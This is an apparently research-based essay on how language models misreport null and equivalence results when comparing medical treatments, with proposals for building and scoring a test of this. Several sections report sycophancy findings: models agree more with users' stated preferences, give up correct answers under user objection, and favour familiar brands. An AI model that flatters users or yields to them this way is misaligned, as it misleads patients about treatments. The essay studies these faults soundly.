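*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 mostly older models with similar conversations. When the user promoted an unproven cancer therapy or doubted a proven one, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when the user's view matched the evidence. Asking the questions in one conversation was safer than asking them separately (5.2% unsafe, compared with 14.7%), which seems to conflict with the larger effect of wording in Yun's conversations.

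The two results are compatible, because a conversation can make a model safer overall and still leave it open to the user's influence. Most of the serious failures in the cancer study were advertisements that the user had asked for, and a model that has already explained the evidence may be less willing to write one. Within conversations, the user's view still raised the unsafe share from 2.2% to 8.1%.

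### When the user already has a favourite

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used a question closer to "which is best?" He asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions where either option was defensible, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. He asked whether each option in turn was the better choice, for example whether Luna was the better name, and the models could answer only yes or no. A model that favoured exactly one option in every decision would therefore say yes half the time.

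The models said yes 48% of the time when the question named only one option, and 31% when it named both. The 31% rate means the models said yes to neither option at least 38% of the time. Parikh interprets this as declining to rank the two, though a "no" could also be a refusal to answer. Naming both options may help a model treat them as equal, which is a reason to name both treatments in a medical question.

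A stated preference had the opposite effect. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the question with "right?" did not raise agreement in many newer models, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than it did with the neutral question. But those models still agreed at least as often as usual with a user who had already decided. The questions were about taste or circumstance, with no trials to consult, so the effect could be smaller for a question about two drugs.

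### Choosing between equal options

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, required GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same price, ratings and ingredients. One was a well-known brand and the other nine were invented. The models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials. Choosing at random would have selected it about 67 times.

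The preference for familiar brands was strong but easy to overcome. An invented brand with clearly better specifications won about 97% of head-to-head comparisons, and it needed a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star to win half the time. Familiarity worked mainly as a tiebreaker, so it would matter most for treatments that are equally effective.

Nobody seems to have tested whether models favour a treatment because it is new. The skincare results suggest that they favour familiar options, but a heavily advertised new drug may also be familiar. Adding claims such as a made-up clinical trial to the invented brand's description raised how often models chose it from about 4% to 73%, even though the products were identical. The models couldn't check the claims, and preferring a product with a trial behind it would be reasonable if the trial were real. But a model would still mislead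 a patient if it chose between equivalent treatments because one had an abstract that overstated its benefits.

The order of the options has a smaller effect. *PerSo* (2026) tested 15 models on choosing the better of two persuaders. Twelve picked the first one 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that order mattered mainly when the two options were close in value, as equivalent treatments are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning may reduce the effect of order. It did so for almost all the models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), but that test used exam questions with a correct answer.

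The skincare experiment required a single choice, so it cannot show whether the models would have accepted a tie. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) let models answer freely when the information given did not settle the question. For example, knowing that someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to figs does not tell us whether they would rather have an apple and a fig or a pear and a plum. On such problems, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model nearly always chose the bundle with the single favourite item, even when the other bundle had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

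Models also fail to report ties in ordinary data. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) included 22 sets of database requests that could be read in two ways because of a tie. No model gave both readings for more than one set.

A model that is offered a tie as an option may not use it well. On a related task, Hosseini and colleagues found that a "not enough information" option helped Gemini recognise unsettled questions but led Claude to choose it even when the answer was settled. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), models compared the severity of mental health cases. GPT-4o-mini never chose a tie, while the small model DeepSeek-R1-8B chose 25, often between cases that differed widely. When comparing treatments, a model that never chose a tie would report false differences, and one that chose ties between unlike treatments would report false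 equivalences.

Models also tend to recommend the same few real treatments. Across the 17 conditions that Flathers and colleagues studied, the most often recommended psychotherapy appeared in a median of 84% of responses and the most often recommended drug in 60%. This is weak evidence that models report false differences, because a model can recommend a drug first for its safety or price without claiming that it works better.

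The models' use of brand names is harder to defend. When they mentioned sertraline, a common antidepressant, they included the brand name Zoloft in 17% of responses to clinicians and 35% of responses to patients. The brand name may help patients recognise the drug, but it could also lead them to pay more for Zoloft when a generic works the same way.

### How researchers rank treatments

Researchers are also tempted to name one treatment as the best. A network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, including some that no trial has compared directly. If trials show how drugs A and B each compare with drug C, the difference between those two results estimates how A compares with B. *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% of published network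 meta-analyses include some measure of rank.

One common measure is the probability that each treatment is the best. As *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains, a computer draws thousands of sets of true effects that are compatible with the data and counts how often each treatment comes first. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* (Rücker and Schwarzer, 2015) shows that two treatments can be compared without simulation. The probability that one is better is Φ(d / SE), where d is its estimated advantage over the other, SE is the standard error of d, and Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. The treatment with the better estimate always gets more than 50%, however uncertain the estimate is.

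Suppose drug A improves symptoms by 0.02 standard deviations more than drug B, with a standard error of 0.05, and the margin is 0.20. The 95% interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about −0.08 to +0.12. It lies well inside the margin, so the drugs are equivalent. But 0.02 / 0.05 is 0.4, and Φ(0.4) is 0.66, so drug A has a 66% chance of ranking first. The table compares this result with two others, using the same margin.

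| Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Chance that A ranks first | Chance that the difference is within the margin | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (0.05) | −0.08 to +0.12 | 66% | Over 99.9% | Equivalence |
| 0.20 (0.50) | −0.78 to +1.18 | 66% | 29% | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 (0.01) | +0.0004 to +0.04 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Equivalence, with a tiny real difference |

The first two results give drug A the same chance of ranking first, although one shows equivalence and the other is inconclusive. In the third, more data make the ranking nearly certain, but the difference is still too small to matter. A model that uses only the ranking cannot distinguish these cases.

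With three or more treatments, the probability of being best can also be higher for a treatment because there is less evidence about it, as *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* warns. Suppose three drugs have the same estimated effect, but two have been tested in many large trials and the third in one small one. The third drug's true effect could easily be far above or far below the others, so it has almost a 50% chance of being best and almost a 50% chance of being worst. Each of the well-studied drugs has only about a 25% chance of being best.

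A measure called SUCRA avoids this by using a treatment's average rank. It runs from 0 for a treatment certain to be last to 1 for one certain to be first. All three drugs in the example would score about 0.5. But SUCRA still ranks treatments even when the differences are trivial, and Rücker and Schwarzer conclude that it has no major advantage over looking at the intervals.

Published rankings can also make small differences between treatments look large. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* describes an analysis of clot-dissolving treatments in which one had a 51.7% chance of being the best at preventing deaths, compared with 21.5% and 18.3% for the next two. The differences between the three were unlikely to matter to patients.

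Evrenoglou and colleagues propose a ranking method that allows ties and apply it to 18 antidepressants. A treatment wins a comparison within a trial if the whole interval lies beyond the margin, or if the estimate lies beyond the margin and the interval excludes zero. Any other result is a tie. If every comparison is a tie, the method gives no ranking.

This prevents a tiny advantage from counting as a win, but it treats inconclusive results as equivalent. Of the five trials in the first section, only trial C would count as a win for the new drug, and the inconclusive trial B would count as a tie. A model trained to reproduce the method's classifications of single trials would make fewer false claims of difference but more false claims of equivalence.

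### Do the differences between antidepressants matter?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether some antidepressants work better than others by enough to guide the choice between them. Suppose 54% of patients respond to one drug and 50% to another. Doctors who think this difference matters can point out that for every 25 patients who took the first drug instead of the second, one more would respond. If the drugs were otherwise alike, there would be little reason to give up that benefit.

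Doctors who doubt that the difference matters can reply that an individual patient's chance of responding is only 4 points higher, which a difference in side effects could easily outweigh. A patient who doesn't respond to the first drug can also try another. If the estimates are precise, the two sides may disagree only about the equivalence margin. The drugs could be equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

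The estimates are often too imprecise for the dispute to be only about margins. Rücker and Schwarzer did two analyses of 59 trials of nine types of drug treatment for depression, and the order of the older tricyclics and the newer SNRIs depended on the analysis. A model should therefore report the evidence on the drugs the patient is choosing between, rather than recommend whichever antidepressant tops a ranking as the most effective or tell patients that all antidepressants are equally good.

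### Recommending one of two equivalent treatments

When two drugs work equally well, a patient who has to start treatment still needs to choose between them, based on side effects, price, convenience and personal preference. A drug that causes drowsiness may suit someone who sleeps badly but not someone who drives for a living. A model given this information can recommend a drug without reporting a false difference in effectiveness, as long as it gives the real reason. If the trials are inconclusive, it can also lean towards the drug that is more likely to work better, provided it says that the evidence is uncertain.

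Patients may hear any recommendation as a claim that the drug works better, especially if the model names a drug first and explains the choice last. A popular model's habit of recommending a familiar brand could also affect millions of patients, whereas one doctor's habit affects a few hundred. An arbitrary choice would do no harm if the drugs were alike in every way that mattered to the patient. But choosing the famous name does harm when the patient pays more for it or has side effects that the other drug would not have caused.

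Refusing to recommend anything would avoid this, but it would leave the patient to choose by brand name or advertising instead. A better answer states the equivalence first and then helps with the choice. Suppose trial A is the best evidence on the two antidepressants, the new one causes more nausea, the old one causes more weight gain, and the old one is cheaper. A model could answer:

"These two drugs work about equally well. In a large trial, the share of people who improved differed by about 1 in 100, and the results suggest that a true difference of more than 4 in 100 is unlikely. The new drug causes more nausea, and the old one causes more weight gain. If you're not more worried about one of these than the other, I'd suggest the old drug because it costs less. Have you taken either before, and do you take any other medicines?"

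The patient can see that the recommendation depends on price, and can ignore it if their insurance covers both drugs. The final question matters because a past bad reaction, or another medicine that interacts with one of the drugs, could change the advice.

After trial B, the first two sentences would have to change. The model could say that slightly more people improved on the new drug, but the trial was too small to show which drug works better. It could still suggest the old drug if the patient cared most about price.

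## How to test for faithful null and equivalence conclusions

The proposed test would use several methods that researchers have already tried on other questions to check whether models can compare a confidence interval with a stated margin.

### Items with a computed answer

Each item is a short trial report that states a margin and gives a 95% confidence interval. A simple program computes the correct verdict from those numbers. This avoids a problem with MedEvidence, whose annotators took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

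Let L and U be the lower and upper ends of the interval for the new treatment's success rate minus the old one's, and let M be the margin. The program applies four rules in order:

1. If L is above −M and U is below +M, the treatments are equivalent.
2. Otherwise, if L is above zero, the new treatment is better, and if U is below zero, the old one is better.
3. Otherwise, if L is above −M, the new treatment is non-inferior, but the trial is inconclusive about whether it is better.
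4. In all other cases, the trial is inconclusive.

These rules give trials A to E the same verdicts as in the first section. For trial D, the answer key should accept "slightly better, but by too little to matter" and reject "works better" on its own.

Non-inferiority trials usually have a margin in only one direction, so the first rule does not apply to them. Instead, the program should report separately whether L is above −M and whether the interval excludes zero. A new drug can be both non-inferior and worse, as in the per-protocol analysis of the MONOI trial.

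The set should contain equal numbers of trials showing a difference, equivalence, non-inferiority and inconclusive results. If every equivalence trial had a difference near zero and every inconclusive one had a difference of 3 or 4 points, a model could answer from the estimate and ignore the interval. The set should therefore include some large equivalence trials with a difference of 2 points and some small inconclusive trials with a difference near zero. The phrase "no significant difference" should appear in both kinds.

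### Where the trials could come from

ClinicalTrials.gov is a good source because its records contain results without the authors' discussion. The results form has separate fields for the type of test, the estimate and both ends of the interval. But the margin goes in a free-text comment, and researchers often leave it out. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015. Only 8 (3%) had a margin in the record at registration. Of the 132 that later posted results, 79 (60%) gave the margin in those results, compared with 196 of 208 publications (94%). Newer trials are only slightly better. Of 327 registered in 2022 and 2023, 30 (9%) stated a margin at registration.

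Anyone building the test would therefore have to take many margins from publications. The published margin matched the one in the posted results in 62 of the 63 trials that gave both. This does not show that the researchers chose the margin before seeing the data, since so few had registered it. This uncertainty matters little for a test of reading, which only checks whether the model interprets the result correctly by the stated margin. It would matter much more if someone used the same verdicts to advise patients.

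Registry data can also produce wrong verdicts if a program compares the wrong groups. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, extracted thousands of treatment comparisons from the registry. In an audit of 100 of them, every number was right, but only 76 compared the right groups. The errors included comparisons between two doses of the same drug and between groups from different stages of a trial. After Koyun added stricter rules, 96 of 100 were correct in a new audit. The final set has 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials.

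An older source is the Evidence Inference dataset from *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2019). A model reads a trial report and decides whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) expanded the dataset to 12,616 questions on 3,346 articles, with answers from doctors. Researchers still use it, for example in *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026).

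The dataset has no equivalence margins, so its "no significant difference" label covers both equivalent and inconclusive results. In one example, infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug, made no significant difference to period pain compared with placebo. Readers can't tell from the label whether the trial ruled out a useful effect. Adding confidence intervals and margins to the dataset would mean going back to the articles.

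Running the new test with the results removed would show how much of a model's score comes from guessing. DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier that had an F1 score of 0.78 when it was given the article. A version that saw only the names of the treatments and the outcome scored 0.51, well above the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing.

A model might also remember a published trial's conclusion. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for predicting trial results that addresses this by using only trials whose results became public after a cutoff date. Manual searches confirmed this for 49 of 50 sampled trials. Some of the contest's questions have the answers "better", "worse" and "not different", but "not different" again means only that the difference was not statistically significant. Someone building a test of equivalence conclusions could use the same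 cutoff method but determine the answers from equivalence margins.

Invented trials also prevent a model from answering from memory, and test builders can make as many as they need. But they are tidier than real reports, so a good score on them alone would not show that a model can find the right numbers in a real article.

### Changing one thing at a time

A total score does not show why a model made its mistakes. To find out, the builder can change one feature of an item and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. The table shows such changes to trial A.

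| Change to trial A | Difference (95% interval) | Margin | Correct verdict | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 (−2 to +4) | 5 | Equivalence | |
| Fewer patients | +1 (−8 to +10) | 5 | Inconclusive | McShane and colleagues varied the p-value |
| Narrower margin | +1 (−2 to +4) | 3 | Non-inferior, but equivalence not shown | Proposal only |
| Larger difference | +9 (+6 to +12) | 5 | The new drug is better | Windisch reversed trial results |
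| Promotional wording | +1 (−2 to +4) | 5 | Equivalence | Yun and colleagues compared abstracts with and without spin |
| Drug names swapped | +1 (−2 to +4) | 5 | Equivalence | Koyun swapped groups in a prediction task |

The numbers within each edited report have to agree. Trial A would have about 2,100 patients per group, but an interval from −8 to +10 implies about 240 per group. If the builder widened the interval and left the old patient numbers in place, a careful model might detect the contradiction and respond to that instead of interpreting the result.

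The narrower margin tests whether the model uses the margin at all. A model that answers "equivalent" with margins of both 5 and 3 points is probably relying only on the difference being small or nonsignificant.

To test the effect of wording, the builder writes several conclusions for the same results. For trial A, one might call the drugs equivalent, and another might describe an "encouraging" response to the new drug. For trial B, one could make the opposite mistake and call the drugs "equally effective". Each trial's numbers stay the same across versions, unlike those in the paired cancer abstracts, so any consistent change in the model's answers must come from the wording.

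Swapping the drugs' names throughout a report tests whether a model relies on their reputations. The name is influencing the model if it prefers the same brand in both versions of trial A, and the description is influencing it if it prefers whichever drug the report calls new. Koyun ran a similar test on models predicting a trial's result from its registered plan. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its predicted direction in 86% of comparisons, so it was responding to which group received which treatment.

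Masking the names doesn't reliably hide the treatments. In the same study, a language model identified the class of the hidden drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The disease, outcome and eligibility criteria often revealed the class. A model reading about "treatment A" may therefore still associate it with a particular level of effectiveness.

The builder should also vary the question, for example by asking "Which drug is best?", "How do the drugs compare?" and "Does this trial show that either drug works better?" In a multiple-choice version, some questions should offer "equivalent" and "the trial does not settle it" as well as the two drugs, and others should offer only the two drugs. Answers to the two-drug questions show which drug the model leans towards, but they should not count towards the rate of false differences, because the model could not report a tie.

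A comparison can accidentally change more than one thing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. SycEval's results suggested that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But in the milder objections, only the "before" version named a specific alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added an "after" version that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations of model and question format.

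"Which is best, Zoloft or Prozac?" differs from "How do these two drugs compare?" both in using the word "best" and in naming the drugs. To measure the effect of "best" alone, the test builder would need to name the drugs in both questions.

Gupta and colleagues also collected 20 answers to every question. If a model abandons the correct answer 20% of the time, its most likely answer is still correct, so a test that recorded only that answer would miss the problem.

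### Scoring 100 answers

Suppose the test has 100 items, leaving aside the non-inferiority trials. The treatments differ in 30 items, they are equivalent in 40, and the result is inconclusive in 30. A false difference is possible on 70 items (the equivalent and inconclusive ones), and a false equivalence on 60 (the inconclusive ones and those with a difference). The table shows three fixed strategies and two imaginary models.

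| | Correct | False differences (of 70) | False equivalences (of 60) | Wrongly called inconclusive (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the drug with the better result | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "no difference" | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Always says "inconclusive" | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Model P | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Always saying "no difference" gets the highest score of the three strategies, but only because equivalent trials are the largest group. If 40 trials showed a difference and 30 showed equivalence, always naming a winner would score highest. Separate error rates don't depend on the size of each group, because each rate is calculated only on the items where that error was possible.

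Models P and Q are both 70% accurate but have opposite faults. Model P's errors would lead some patients to pay more for a drug that is no better. Model Q's errors would lead some patients to believe that their choice makes no difference when it does, or when nobody knows whether it does. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure could make either model worse by trying to correct the wrong fault.

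The last column is necessary because a model that always answers "inconclusive" avoids both main errors but is useless to patients. The scorer should also count how often a model names the worse drug as the better one in a trial with a real difference, because this is the most harmful mistake.

DeYoung and colleagues published a breakdown of this kind in 2020. Their classifier reported a significant difference in 16% of the cases that doctors had labelled "no significant difference". It labelled 11% of the significant increases and 15% of the significant decreases as "no difference". Without margins, though, nobody can tell how many of its "no difference" answers were false equivalences.

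A small test can't rule out a low error rate, even when the model makes no errors. If a model reports no false differences on 70 items, its true rate of reporting them could still be as high as about 4%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

### Scoring answers in free text

Chatbots mostly answer patients in paragraphs, so the test should include answers in the model's own words. For each answer, a scorer can record whether it says that one drug works better, that the drugs work equally well or that the evidence does not settle the question. If the answer recommends a drug, the scorer should also record the reason, because "I'd suggest the old drug because it costs less" does not claim that the old drug works better.

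Some answers will contain more than one claim, like the leukaemia summary that described survival as unchanged and then as improved. The scorer should count every claim, and must also distinguish "there is no difference" from "the trial found no clear difference", since only the first is a claim of equivalence.

With 100 items, six versions of each and 20 answers to every version, the test produces 12,000 answers. That is too many for people to read, so most builders would use another language model as the judge. The judge should record the claim made in each answer without access to the correct verdict, and a program should then compare the recorded claim with the verdict. This makes the score depend less on how the judge itself would interpret the trial.

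People still need to check a sample of the judge's work. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The analysis excluded responses that were cut short and those on which the four people split evenly, which left 35. The judge agreed with the majority on 83% of the remaining responses (kappa 0.70), about as well as the people agreed with one another (kappa 0.63). With only 35 responses, the 95% interval for the 83% figure is about 67% to 92%.

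When the judge disagreed with the majority, it nearly always marked a correct response as incorrect. Gupta and colleagues point out that this bias largely cancels when they compare two versions of a prompt. However, it inflates estimates of how often a model makes an error.

Suppose a judge detects 90% of false equivalences but also flags 10% of the answers that contain none. If a model's true rate is 5%, the measured rate will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. The builder can correct for this after measuring both of the judge's rates in a large enough human check. The true rate is (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured rate, s is the share of real errors that the judge detects, and f is the share of other answers that it flags. Here that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%.

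Checking one version of a judge model does not show that the next version is reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three models as judges of research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. A builder who changes judges between two tests could mistake the effect of the change for an improvement in the model being tested. Rescoring the old answers with the new judge would avoid this, if people had checked the new judge first.

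Even a simple scoring program can distort the results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answers to maths problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57% on the same replies. The test's builder should therefore fix the extraction rule in advance and report unreadable answers separately.

### Showing that a bias has gone

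Suppose a developer retrains a model to stop promotional wording from affecting it, then runs the test again. Of the 70 items where a false difference is possible, the model reports one only with promotional wording on 5 items and only without it on 2. The rate of false differences is 4.3 percentage points higher with promotional wording (3/70), with a 95% interval from about −3 to +12. The result is nonsignificant, so the developer announces that the bias is gone.

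This is the same mistake as calling two drugs equivalent after trial B. To support the claim, the developer has to set a margin in advance and use the two one-sided tests to show that the remaining effect lies within it. Developers rarely do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (a version that needs less memory) performs as well as the original, and found none with a margin stated in advance.

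The number of items needed depends on D, the share of items whose two versions get different scores, and M, the margin, both written as proportions. The developer needs about D × ((1.645 + 1.282) / M)² items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero. Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, but equivalence requires both to pass, and the chance of that is only about 60%.

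If the scores differ on 10% of items, a margin of 5 points requires 343 items and a margin of 2 points requires 2,141. A false difference must be possible on all of these items, so the full test would need about 490 items for the 5-point margin or 3,060 for the 2-point margin. A 100-item test can detect a large bias, but it is far too small to show that the bias is gone.

Equal accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models were right on different items. A developer should therefore report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, as well as the overall difference.

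There is no standard equivalence margin for a model's behaviour. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points because that is the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by less than 5 points, so the results counted as equivalent, like those of trial D. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gaps between its stronger and weaker groups of models were 30 to 48 points. It also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the margin.

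For medical advice, the equivalence margin should depend on how much harm a false difference could do. If a million patients each read a summary of a promotional report, an effect of 5 percentage points means that 50,000 more of them are told of a false difference. A developer would have trouble defending that effect as too small to matter, except perhaps where the treatments cost the same and are equally safe.

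The sycophancy study shows how hard it is to confirm a null. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer concisely from the user's objection to the original question. When the small model Qwen3-4B gave free-text answers, the rate at which it followed the user changed by only 0.7 points across 196 items. The researchers had set a margin of 4.5 points, and the result passed the equivalence test (p = 0.0415). The implied 90% interval is about −2.9 to +4.3 points, so the test would have failed with a margin of 4 points.

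Their other nonsignificant results were less clear. On 36 multiple-choice items, a similar change lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points, which the researchers call unresolved. Their bound for this result is 15.2 points, wider than 4.5 because there were fewer items. Such a bound describes what the data can exclude, but it is not a margin in the sense used for trials, because a small test does not make a difference less important. Zhang and Yang use the clearer term "exclusion bounds" for the limits they report with their null results.

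Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the smallest equivalence margin that the data support. The study tested whether language models can tell when a researcher has altered their internal computation. In 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' reports ranked the altered run higher 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The effect was too small to be useful, but the sample was so large that a confidence interval for it excluded zero. At the 5% level, the data ruled out an advantage over guessing of 0.11 percentage points but not one of 0.10.

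For any result, this tightest margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. In the retraining example it is 4.3 + 1.645 × 3.7, or about 10.4 points. The developer could truthfully say that any remaining effect of promotional wording is probably below 10.4 points, and readers could decide whether that is good enough. The result would count as a finding of equivalence only if the developer had named a margin at least that wide beforehand.

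A tight bound can still depend on how answers are scored. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers as reports of no change instead of excluding them, the estimate moved by 32 times its original size and changed sign. A developer should run the equivalence test under each reasonable rule for unclear answers and claim success only if it passes under all of them.

Passing is also not enough, because a model that answers "inconclusive" to everything is unaffected by promotional wording. The developer also has to show that the retrained model recognises real differences about as often as before, using a non-inferiority test on the trials where one treatment is better. If retraining changes the score on 10% of those trials, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 250 trials.

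## Where the tendency may come from and how training could change it

A test can show that a model reports false differences, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Researchers have suggested three explanations: journals publish too few null results, searches favour papers that support a claim, and the people who rate models' answers give decisive ones higher ratings. Experiments support part of the last explanation. The other two are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from outside medicine.

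### Null results missing from the record

Much of what models learn about treatments comes from published papers, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence that these papers are a biased sample. In a survey of more than 4,600 papers from many fields, the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. About two thirds of the null results from one set of US government-funded experiments were never written up. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Scientists may save registered reports for their riskier ideas, so selective publication may not explain the whole gap.

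If researchers run 100 trials comparing two equally effective drugs, about 5 will find a significant difference by chance. If journals publish those 5 and a third of the other 95, about 14% of the published trials will show a difference. Even a model that processes every paper correctly could therefore be exposed to such results nearly three times as often as they occur across all 100 trials.

Selective publication makes one drug look better than another only if it favours that drug. If the makers of two antidepressants hide their failed placebo trials equally often, both drugs look better than they are, but the comparison between them doesn't change. A new drug gets an advantage over an older one if journals prefer results in its favour, or if its maker hides more failed trials.

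Lee's paper reports no experiments but proposes two. In the first, models would see the plans of 200 to 500 completed trials and estimate each one's chance of success. Lee expects them to give the failed trials chances that are too high. But an unbiased model could look too optimistic if judged only on the failed trials. If 60% of the trials succeeded and a model gave every trial a 60% chance, its average for the failures would be 60%, even though it had no overall bias. A better measure is the model's average prediction for all the trials minus the share that succeeded.

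Wang and colleagues came close to this experiment with their contest for predicting trial results. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 71% on one set of trials and 74% on another when it predicted whether a treatment would do significantly better than its comparator. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on trials that succeeded and the accuracy on trials that failed, so it does not show whether the wrong predictions were too optimistic.

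The biology experiments of Igoe and colleagues give some evidence against inherited optimism. A typical hypothesis was that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The researchers gave the models up to 16 results from related experiments and used a further experiment, which the models did not see, to determine whether the hypothesis was true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low on average, whereas an inherited expectation that most experiments succeed should have made them too high. But the researchers had selected equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. If most such hypotheses are false in practice, low probabilities were a sensible starting point. Telling the models to start from 50% slightly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

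The same study found another fault that could lead models to report false differences. After seeing new results, all the models changed their probabilities by more than the outcomes justified. For the small model Qwen3, answering without reasoning first, the changes were about eight times too large. A model that overreacts to one favourable trial could call a drug better on weak evidence, even if it had no general bias towards success.

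Models also produce too many differences when they stand in for people in psychology experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main published effects, and notes that models often produce larger effects than people do and significant results where the original study found none. Training on a literature with few null results could cause this. Simulated participants who vary less than real ones could also cause it, because less variation can make a small difference statistically significant.

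### A model of bias building up

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems for research could amplify the bias in the literature. It starts from a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. These gaps reflect more than missing null results, because false positives and replications too small to detect a real effect also widen them.

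Chauhan then assumes that retrieval favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4, writing by 1.3 and automated evaluation by 1.2. Multiplying these gives about 2.18. If the factors applied to odds, a literature split evenly for and against a treatment would look 69% favourable after all three stages (2.18 / 3.18).

Nobody measured these factors in a working system. Chauhan chose conservative values based on related research, some of it on other biases. The factor for writing draws on Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models broaden conclusions, but models can also broaden null results. The factor for evaluation is based partly on a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first. Chauhan also defines every factor as at least 1, so the calculation cannot show a stage that corrects the bias. In the cancer trials, plain-language summaries kept the original spin at about the same strength, which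 suggests a factor near 1 for that kind of writing.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that the stages are independent. Suppose retrieval has a factor of 1.8 on half the questions and 1 on the rest, and writing has a factor of 1.6 on half and 1 on the rest. The averages are 1.4 and 1.3, and their product is 1.82. If both biases affect the same questions, the average combined factor is (1.8 × 1.6 + 1) / 2, or 1.94. Chauhan expects such overlap and concludes that the true amplification may be higher than 2.18. It could also be lower, because once a search has returned only favourable papers, the later stages can add little bias.

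### Adding the missing results

Chauhan proposes databases that models could search for null results, each listed with its effect size and confidence interval. Lee's second experiment would test whether such records help. Models would predict trial results with no extra information, with related successful trials, with related failures, with both, or with both and an explanation of each failure. Lee expects predictions to be worse with successes alone than with no extra information, and best when the failures are explained.

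For each trial, Wang and colleagues gave the models about 15 similar completed trials with results from the registry. This raised the balanced accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about superiority by less than 1 point. When the extra trials led a model to a wrong answer, the model had usually missed a small but important difference between them and the trial in question.

Training on records of failures could also lead models to report equivalence that the evidence doesn't show. Lee separates failures of method, such as a trial with too few patients, from sound experiments that found no effect. Failures of method are often inconclusive, while a sound experiment may show equivalence if its confidence interval is narrow enough. Labelling both "no effect" in a database would repeat the mistake Altman and Bland described in 1995 of treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

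### Searches that favour one side

A model that searches for evidence may find a biased selection even if the full record is balanced. Chauhan points out that a query based on a claim tends to resemble the papers that support it. Chauhan also notes that authors often leave negative findings out of the titles and abstracts that search engines rely on. A search for "new antidepressant more effective" could therefore miss a paper that mentions the comparison only in a table.

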